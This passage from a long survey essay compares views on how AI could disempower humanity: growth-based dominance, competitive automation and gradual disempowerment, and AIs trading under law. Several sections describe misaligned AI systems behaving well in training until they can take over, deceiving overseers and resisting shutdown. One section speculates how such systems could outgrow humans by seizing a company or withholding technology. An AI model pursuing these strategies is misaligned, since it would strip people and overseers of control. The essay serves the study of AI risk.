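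The dispersal of the hardware might also protect people politically, since no single company's AI systems could overpower everyone else's. Karnofsky replies to this "balance of power" objection that only the totals for AI and for humanity matter if AI systems everywhere have goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. But if the AIs instead reliably served their owners, a hundred million of them working for a million different owners would add to what humans can do, and some would guard against the others. Karnofsky can count all AIs on one side only if they coordinate across rival companies and countries.

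## The view that AI-led growth could leave humans a negligible share without a fight

In Karnofsky's account, AI systems outgrow humanity and then overpower it. Outgrowing it might be enough, because a party whose economy kept growing faster than everyone else's would end up with nearly all the world's output without having to attack anyone. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, and in an appendix he asks the same about a company. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held. His essay helps show what a misaligned AI would have to achieve to win this way, though it is not about misaligned AI, which would start from a very different position.

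### Why a lead can widen

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both double, it will still be eight times the size.

Davidson thinks AI could end this pattern. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its extra output on chips and machines, which act as new workers and produce more output. If technology stood still, this loop might only lead to faster exponential growth. But some of the new workers would do research, so each round of machines would be better than the last and growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. If they are right, leads will not widen as he describes.

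To show what would happen to countries' shares, he uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the world consists of two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40 that neither trade with nor copy each other, and k = 0.0005. The larger bloc initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller one at 2%. After 30 years, the larger bloc's output has reached 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller one's 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100.

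| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the dates are not predictions. The smaller bloc loses almost all of its share even though its output nearly triples. Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a similar future for countries without their own frontier AI. Their people might live well by today's standards while their exports buy an ever smaller share of the world economy and their governments lose any say in what happens.

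The smaller bloc also stays 16.7 years behind the larger one. It takes that long to grow from 40 to 60, where the larger bloc started, and then follows the same path. The gap in output widens because more and more growth fits into those years. Davidson makes the same point without the equation. At today's growth rate of 3%, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. So the argument does not depend on taking the equation literally, which would mean that the larger bloc reaches infinite output after 33 years and four months.

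This depends on both blocs having the same k. If the smaller bloc turned its output into growth 1.5 times as effectively, the two would always grow at the same rate and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. If it did any better, it would overtake the larger bloc. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that an authoritarian country could expand its industry faster than a democracy by reinvesting more of its output or by ignoring environmental regulations. The smaller bloc could also get more growth out of less output by copying the leader.

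### Trade and self-sufficiency

Real countries trade, so they grow as trading blocs. Davidson notes that this rules out the simplest version of his argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, their bloc would have three quarters of world output and would outgrow it. With the same k as before, the American share would fall to about 1% by year 26. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest by refusing to trade.

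He considers this difficult but plausible. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of theirs to eight thirds, the US would produce about 70% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, since its rise took four centuries and left it far short of half. Other countries had also adopted much of the same industry by 1900. A coalition might not need such a rise, because the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

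A leader that refused to trade would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, for example, the US would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. But if output doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months and still be ahead of its rivals. It might also avoid a sudden break, either by using the threat of one to demand terms of trade that preserved its lead, or by withdrawing gradually so that its own output never fell. Davidson thinks gradual withdrawal is especially plausible, and isn't convinced by the objection that a leader would need to keep trading.

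### Copying the leader

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can buy, imitate or steal discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson adds that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model by itself made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer.

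A government that wanted to stop this would have to work against its own companies. Each company gains by selling abroad, even though every sale teaches foreigners something. AI strengthens the incentive to sell abroad, because cognitive work is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the US. In Davidson's example, an American AI teaches German workers to use German machines to build better robots, which then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the US, even if the US is far ahead in AI.

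He can think of two groups that might make the effort to prevent copying. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. The other, which he thinks is more likely, is a coalition such as the US and its allies. They already restrict sales of AI chips to rivals and could extend those restrictions.

Events in 2026 suggest that governments and companies can at least delay the spread of AI. According to Leicht, Anthropic released its Mythos model in April to a list of customers that at first included no firm or government outside the US, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. By late May, only a handful of American firms had access to the most capable model, and they had been using it for two months. Leicht thinks even a two-month lead could compound once models do valuable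 research, and that in fields such as financial trading or cyberattacks, no model is good enough if an opponent has a better one.

Against this, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He argues that past technological revolutions shifted power to the country that could spread a technology throughout its economy, which was not necessarily the country that pioneered it. A leading country that restricted access to its best AI to stop foreigners from copying it might also keep it from most of its own firms.

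The value of a lead also depends on who makes the discoveries. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued against the view that trade and theft would always keep several projects close together. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate a rival. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough.

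Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He compares two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. This represents projects that keep their discoveries secret, and it matches the constant 16.7 years in the example above. If the leader instead makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from published work, it is as if a strong wind provided nine tenths of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a single company could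 gain a decisive advantage if it did around 30% of the relevant research.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how the gaps between a leading economy and a following one change in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Copying and the time it takes to build things hold back the leader's advantage. Thousands of simulations with very different assumptions produced two patterns. In one the gap closes, and in the other even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion can produce the second pattern, but so can experience or reinvestment without one.

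Sytsma also found that followers' efforts are much more effective if they act while the gap is small. They have a reasonable chance of stopping a lead that comes from reinvestment, but little chance once an intelligence explosion is under way. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that everyone can deploy it reliably, so the results show which mechanisms could produce dominance, not how likely it is.

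### A precedent for the next split

Davidson raises one more objection to his own argument. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, since most of them would lose out in a later split.

He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might let them make binding promises never to split again. A bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within it could use against the others. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing, though the one about government holds only as long as the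 government doesn't depend on the people who want to break away.

### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could capture the rest might multiply its output about a billionfold, or 30 doublings, if it did not run out of materials. A country with a temporary lead in technology could use it to claim nearly all the resources of the solar system before others could get there.

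It is uncertain whether a country could raise its share this way. One with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, especially as its rivals would know what was at stake. It could take over 90% if the first arrivals had a large advantage. But Davidson points out that even a proportional division would matter, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, the others can catch up by copying. A country that once had 90% of world output would then lose most of its lead. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, the others would have only a tenth of the solar system's resources even after copying all the leader's technology.

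### Whether others would stand by

Davidson deliberately excludes the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission, because their governments would also see the growth figures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that scholars since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war. A country that expected its share of world output to fall from 40% to 2% might decide to fight while it still could.

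A country falling behind economically might also think it could rely on nuclear weapons, which allow even a poor country to deter a rich one. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether this deterrence would last. Some analysts worry that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence without gaps, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Economic size might matter too. In Forethought's podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, which they think would be enough for military dominance.

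A peaceful alternative would be for countries to agree to grow more slowly. Damon Binder, a physicist who has studied how fast an automated economy could grow, told Forethought in 2026 that competition makes such restraint unstable.

### Could one company do it?

A company would start from a far smaller share than a country. Davidson imagines a company becoming the only supplier of the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research first and then buying up most of the world's chips. It would then control almost all the world's cognitive work, but it would still need machines to act on what its AI systems worked out. The world's stock of buildings, machines and other productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy.

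So the company would have to build its own machines before a rival caught up. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If its machines could double in number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world had at the start. But he expects that soon after AGI arrives, machines will take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

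In a later note, Davidson wrote that he had started the nine months at the wrong moment. They should start after a period of rapid software improvement, when the company's AI would be much better than the first AGI and might design machines that double faster. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thinks it unlikely. The company would also have to prevent government intervention the whole time. Its managers could refuse every sale that helped competitors catch up, which would give it one advantage over a country.

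### If the actor were a misaligned AI population

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma works out what would happen if the growing party were a population of misaligned AI systems. Extending their reasoning to that case is speculative, and the AI systems would start from a much worse position because they would own nothing at first. In the hyperbolic equation, a larger economy grows faster, so a newcomer with 1% of the world economy would need a k 99 times as high as everyone else's just to keep its share. If humans reinvested a quarter of their output and the AI systems reinvested everything, that would account for a factor of four, but the AI systems would still have to be about 25 times as good at turning investment into growth.

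AI systems would be unlikely to grow in isolation, though, because their income would at first come from selling to people. They would share an economy with humans, and each group's share of wealth would depend on how much it earned and saved. Suppose that all wealth earns 100% a year, that the AI systems save everything, and that humans spend half of what they earn. An AI population that began with 1% of the world's wealth would own half of it after 16 years. One that began with a million dollars would need about 69 years, because human wealth would also be growing by 50% a year. Saving alone would therefore be a slow way to outgrow humanity, even in such a fast-growing economy. To do it within a few years, the AI systems would need much higher returns than everyone else.

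AI systems that rented servers would also lose part of their returns to the owners of the data centres. In Davidson's example, German factory owners can hold out for most of the profit when several AI companies need their machines, and data centre owners could do the same when AI systems competed for their servers. An AI population would also be subject to other people's taxes everywhere because, unlike a country, it would have no territory of its own. These disadvantages would largely disappear if AI systems took over a company that already had property, customers and a legal identity. In his review, Kokotajlo says that when he pictures a company taking over a government, he usually assumes that the company's own AIs have already taken over the company. In that case, Davidson's calculation for a company would apply with little change.

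The AI population's main advantage would be that humans might be unable to copy its technology. In the twentieth century, technology spread between people of roughly equal ability. If AI systems replaced their designs every three months and human engineers took a year to work out how a machine was made, the engineers would always be four generations behind. People could still buy the machines and become richer by using them, as patients benefit from drugs they could never have designed, but they couldn't compete with the makers.

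Whether this happened would depend largely on whether people had other AI systems they could trust. An honest system only slightly behind the best could copy the misaligned systems' discoveries at machine speed, and those systems would have to reveal something about their discoveries to sell them. Davidson wonders whether American companies might instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy their technology. Misaligned systems with a common aim could withhold such help without being told to. If such systems did most of the world's research and kept it to themselves, humans would benefit little from it, and there would be little of the wind that pushes the human car along in Kokotajlo's analogy.

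The spread of technology between countries would not protect humans in that case. When American AI runs robots in German factories, Germany keeps up with the US because the robots are in Germany. But if the same misaligned system directed the factories in both countries, every new factory would add to what it controlled, whichever country was ahead.

Space would suit an AI population better than Earth does, because machines do not need air or food, and nobody owns the sunlight there or could charge rent for it. But the AI systems would first need rockets, launch sites and factories to get there. People own all of these today, and a government that saw the danger could refuse permission to launch.

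## The view that competition between firms and states would hand the economy to AI

Karnofsky and Davidson both describe a party that sets out to win. Other writers think people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system trying to take it or any person wanting to give it away. If AI does a job faster or more cheaply than people, the companies and governments that hand the job over will gain customers, revenue and power at the expense of those that don't. After enough of these decisions, people could have little influence left.

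### An economy that pursues what it can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that machine learning is good at raising any quantity developers can measure. Much of what people care about is hard to measure, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a police department that wants less crime can track reported crime. Preventing burglaries would lower the figure, but so would making them harder to report. Christiano draws the same contrast between reported life satisfaction and a good life, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

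A system far better than people at improving such figures would also find far more ways to improve them without benefiting anyone. In Christiano's story, profits keep growing, but increasingly through manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Investors who try to do good with their money are surrounded by advisers who convince them they have succeeded. People sense that something is wrong and pass reforms, but officials judge the reforms by other proxies. A country that really slows down falls behind the rest.

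The second part of his story is more abrupt. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems, and some of these might seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, since that is how a system gains influence, and would keep behaving well until so much of society ran on them that people could not recover if many of them failed at once. This is close to Karnofsky's revolution. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post's wording had led readers, including a Vox journalist, to imagine a future without a military takeover. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that the slow first part might last only about a year before machines took over by force. He was describing how things would go wrong if they did, and his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid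 a catastrophe.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies gradually stop needing people. Software firms sell tools that first advise managers and then replace them, and companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

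At first people benefit. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make an antitrust case against the companies, because that would require showing that consumers are worse off. The companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies no longer need to keep anyone happy, and their activities gradually use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

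Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original story companies abandoned them for digital currencies. The ending stays the same, because competitive pressure replaces whoever is slowest at each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to hold back one person. Shutting down or correcting one company's AI would likewise leave the process running, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself. He says researchers have yet to work out how much of it would be tolerable.

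The weakest step in this story is the claim that the companies would stop benefiting their owners. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would pay out profits when they asked for them, and it would work hard to secure food and air for them if these became scarce. Competition pushes every company to produce as much as it can, but that does not explain why nobody would receive the proceeds.

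One possible explanation is that alignment comes in degrees and some of it is lost each time people delegate. A board might stop holding regular meetings with its AI manager because they slow the company down, even though it would prefer that all companies keep them. If each handover preserved 99% of what the owners wanted, only 37% would remain after a hundred handovers. But this assumes that the losses accumulate and nobody corrects them. An owner who carefully reviewed the company's aims once a year could undo much of the loss, though this would cause a short delay.

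### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks the AI systems that spread most will tend to be ones that act against human interests. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions involves DNA, so they can also hold for ideas, products or software. AI systems seem to meet all three because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse the designs and data of successful models, and some models win far more users than others.

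One company might tell its AI never to break the law, and another might tell its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls traits "selfish" if they help a system spread at the expense of people, whether or not the system intends anything. These traits include deceiving overseers and being hard to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand.

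A small advantage is enough for one kind of AI system to spread widely if there are many rounds of copying. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are lax about the law, and that in each round every 100 lax systems become 112 while every 100 strict ones become 110. The lax systems will make up half of the total after about 255 rounds. That takes 255 years if a round lasts a year, but less than nine months if it lasts a day. This is why Hendrycks stresses how quickly one generation of AI could follow another.

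He also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one round to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait (1 for a lax system and 0 for a strict one), w is the number of copies each system leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right is selection. The second is change during copying, including any changes developers make on purpose. In the example, selection raises the lax share from 1% to 1.018% in the first round. Developers could cancel this by finding and retraining fewer than one in fifty of the lax systems each round. So the three conditions show that selection will occur, but its effect also depends on how much people correct the systems. Hendrycks would reply that systems able to hide their laxity would be the ones to escape correction.

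It is also uncertain whether selection would favour the traits Hendrycks fears. As evidence that competition erodes safety, he points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later systems taught themselves and became harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that deceptive systems outcompete honest ones. His example of web browsers suggests the opposite. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, so selection gave them what they wanted. He answers that selection also rewards systems that only appear useful, and that people will find it harder to tell the difference once AI systems know more than they do.

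### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this view, and its argument does not depend on AI systems being deceptive or selfish. The paper starts from the question of why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that all three have always needed people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

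US workers receive about 60% of the country's output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. If AI did nearly all the work, workers would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those as well.

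Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, through shares or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Rising wages would not rule out either. In a simplified model the paper presents, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over all of them.

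On culture, they argue that ideas and customs have always needed human hosts. An ideology can harm its followers, but one that destroys them dies out with them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. That limit disappears if AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became part of the data for later models, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little damage, but it seems to survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

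States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and listen to them. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Such income tends to make a state less responsive to its citizens, but not always. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Oil states also still need human police, so a state with automated police would lose a check on its power that oil states have kept.

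Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these systems would keep each other in line, with the state regulating companies and the culture restraining the state. One system can influence another for better or worse, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not go hungry, but they would rely on the government for their income when it no longer depended on them. Using state regulation to protect culture carries a similar risk, since it would give the government more power over what people hear.

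### How one firm's choice spreads

A made-up example shows how this could begin. Two workshops, Harlow and Marsh, make metal parts to order, and both use AI to write their quotes. At Harlow, a person approves each quote before it goes out, while Marsh sends its quotes without approval. Each approval takes six minutes of staff time at $50 an hour, so it costs $5. If one quote in five leads to an order, Harlow spends $25 on approvals for each order. Marsh can charge $25 less per order and make the same profit. It also replies within a minute at any time, while a customer who writes to Harlow on Friday evening hears back on Monday.

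At first Harlow may still do better. If the AI makes a $2,000 mistake in one quote out of 200 and the approver catches all of them, each approval saves $10 on average, twice its $5 cost. When the AI improves to one such mistake in 2,000 quotes, each approval saves only $1. Harlow's owner now loses $4 on every quote and starts losing orders, so she tells the approver to check one quote in ten, and later only the largest. These decisions make business sense, but the approver had also been turning away customers with bad safety records and giving struggling ones more time to pay. Nobody had counted this as a benefit of employing her, and it stops when her job ends.

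The change then spreads through the trade. Customers set their purchasing systems to ignore any workshop that takes more than five minutes to reply, so the remaining workshops have to drop human approval of quotes, whatever their owners think of it. Young people stop training to price metalwork because they see no future in it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". As a result, after some years few people could approve a quote competently even if a workshop wanted them to. The town collects less tax from wages and more from the workshops' profits. When someone proposes a law requiring human approval, the trade association, which Marsh now largely funds, lobbies against it.

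The pressure is weaker where mistakes are expensive. If a faulty part could crash an aircraft and the average mistake cost $1 million, each approval would still save $500 at the lower error rate. Workshops making such parts would keep their approvers until AI made far fewer mistakes, or until a second AI system became better than people at finding them.

### In what sense the AI is misaligned

The AI at Marsh writes accurate quotes, as its owner intended, so it is not misaligned in the usual sense. The four accounts differ on whether the systems involved are misaligned in this sense, and therefore on how much it would help to align individual systems better.

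| Account | What competition favours | Does each AI do what its owner wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Systems that improve measurable proxies | No, it pursues the proxy and not what the owner meant by it |
| Critch | Companies that decide and produce fastest | Roughly, but less so as owners check less |
| Hendrycks | Systems that spread, including by deceiving people | Often not |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that do not wait for people | It may do so in every case |

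If researchers learned to make AI systems do what their owners really meant, that would remove the main cause of the outcome Christiano describes and greatly weaken Hendrycks's argument. The fourth account, by Kulveit and colleagues, would still apply. They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines, to mean how far a system gives people what they want. By this measure, the haulage trade is misaligned even if its AI systems are obedient. In the paper's extreme case, nearly all economic activity goes into building computers and running calculations that are of no use to any human.

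In this view, people lose influence to AI-run production as a whole, which has no plan and which nobody can negotiate with. No individual system is an AI competitor in the strict sense.

### Could owners and voters still choose?

The extreme case seems to require owners who never spend their profits. Someone owns Marsh, and she can take money out whenever she likes. In a fast-growing economy, this would put the company at only a small disadvantage to its competitors. Suppose an AI-run company can double in size every year if it reinvests all its income. If it pays 1% of its income to its owner, it grows by 99% a year and after ten years is only 5% smaller than a rival that pays out nothing. If it started with $1 million, it would be paying its owner nearly $10 million a year by then. So competition alone would take a very long time to make such payments impossible.

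The calculation is less reassuring about human control over decisions. An owner can take 1% of the income without slowing the company much, but if she wants to approve 1% of its decisions herself, the company's systems may have to wait for her. Payments to owners also help only people who own something, and most people live on their wages. Restraint is also more dangerous for companies at the start, when they are small, rivals are close and losing an order can mean bankruptcy.

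People without shares could still use their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point in defending its proposal to have AI agents do business through a new kind of company with a human owner. The paper responds to the worry that this would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway, and that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". It adds that an owner has no reason to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals. This last point is a good answer to the worry about an AI that wants wealth for itself, but it does not help Harlow, whose AI has no private goals.

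Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less as politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain what they mean. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the reasoning of the Harlow example to government. Once AI systems allocate public resources, institutions that regard human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck have reason to remove it. But a legislature, unlike Harlow, does not lose orders to a faster rival within a week, and voters can punish a government that stops listening to them. The argument is stronger for defence, where a slow decision could lose a war.

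### Could aligned AI prevent it?

If AI systems did what people wanted, people could ask them where this was leading and what to do about it. Shulman made a version of this argument in his exchange with Christiano. He thought a long period of drift was unlikely because it would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a mixed world, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's stayed loyal, but he expected one of the extremes.

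A warning would not be enough, however, because Harlow's owner already understands what is happening to her trade. She needs an agreement with the other workshops. AI could help the owners make and keep one by representing each of them, finding terms they could all accept and checking that everyone complied. It could represent citizens against large companies in the same way. This would work only if people used their AI systems for it, and the companies with the most to lose from an agreement would also have the most AI to argue against it.

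Even so, the possibility weakens the claim that aligning individual systems would do little for society. Kulveit and colleagues say only that such alignment is "not sufficient", which leaves open that it could help a great deal.

### Could regulators bind everyone at once?

A national law requiring human approval of every quote would solve Harlow's problem within that country, because every workshop would pay the same $5 and none would lose orders by it. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop the kind of selection he describes, but says it would have to be global and on an unprecedented scale. In the last of Critch's three versions, governments demand detailed reports from the production web and its banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's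 post, expected something similar with mergers. AI-run companies could combine more easily than human ones, and a country that let its whole economy merge under one AI might gain an advantage over countries that forbade it.

Whether rules survive depends on how much a country loses by keeping them. If approvals add 1% to the price of metal parts, a large country can afford them or put a tariff on parts made without them. A group of countries with more than half of world output could go further, since outsiders would lose by staying out. Critch himself notes that competition has sometimes pushed standards up, and that it works differently in different industries. Existing rules also create some of the pressure to replace people with AI. Employers must pay social security contributions and follow safety standards when they hire people, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that they have few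 comparable duties when they use AI. A government could reduce that difference without banning any use of AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is the fullest published criticism of these ideas. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as passive onlookers. Workers have organised against machines that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. He adds that the workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were. He expects people who depend on the AI industry to form a bloc that defends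 it, and imagines serious conflict between the two sides. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its economy.

Jedlička's charge that the paper contains only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider how the economy, culture and the state might check one another, and explain why they expect those checks to fail. They also discuss protest, though mainly to argue that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. That argument applies to a late stage, and much less to the earlier years, when governments still need human police and workers can still strike. Resistance would have the best chance in those earlier years. Jedlička, however, acknowledges that the movements he cites as historical examples often had short-lived direct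 effects. The screenwriters are a better precedent because they demanded rules on the use of AI rather than its abolition.

Resistance also requires people to notice what they are losing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with AI agents. The first workers to lose out may therefore blame other people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control of the armed forces might go undetected until people have given up their authority, and says that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that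 AI mostly makes. The second figure would be hard to measure accurately, because a workshop where someone approved 2,000 quotes a day without reading them would report that people made all its decisions.

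## The view that misaligned AIs would trade with humans and live under law

Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers think misaligned AI systems would trade with humans under shared laws, because this would usually get them more of what they want than fighting would. People already deal this way with others whose goals they do not share. Two supermarket chains would each be glad to see the other close, but neither burns down the other's warehouses, and a farmer sells wheat to a miller without caring how the miller spends the profit. If AIs behaved similarly, humans could fall far behind them and still live well, as long as humans had something to sell or the AIs respected what they owned.

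### Sharing laws instead of values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued that having a law both humans and robots can accept matters more than robots having the right values. Such a law would keep the peace and allow trade between parties that wanted very different things. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he attributed the fear of robots with different values to an inherited fear of strangers. Early humans could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts, law and treaties have since allowed people to live alongside others who look, talk and act differently.

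The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Hanson comparing life among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect her property. If robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves, he thinks people's "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. Using the same law matters because robots that took human property would weaken the rules that protected their own.

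In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Richard Hanania lists the post among Hanson's main contributions to a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. One reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, makes a milder objection. It says that people with different tastes can trade happily, but that you would be far better off if the whole world economy were aimed at making you happy than if you had to buy things from it. Hanson could accept this and still think a shared law is easier to achieve than such an economy.

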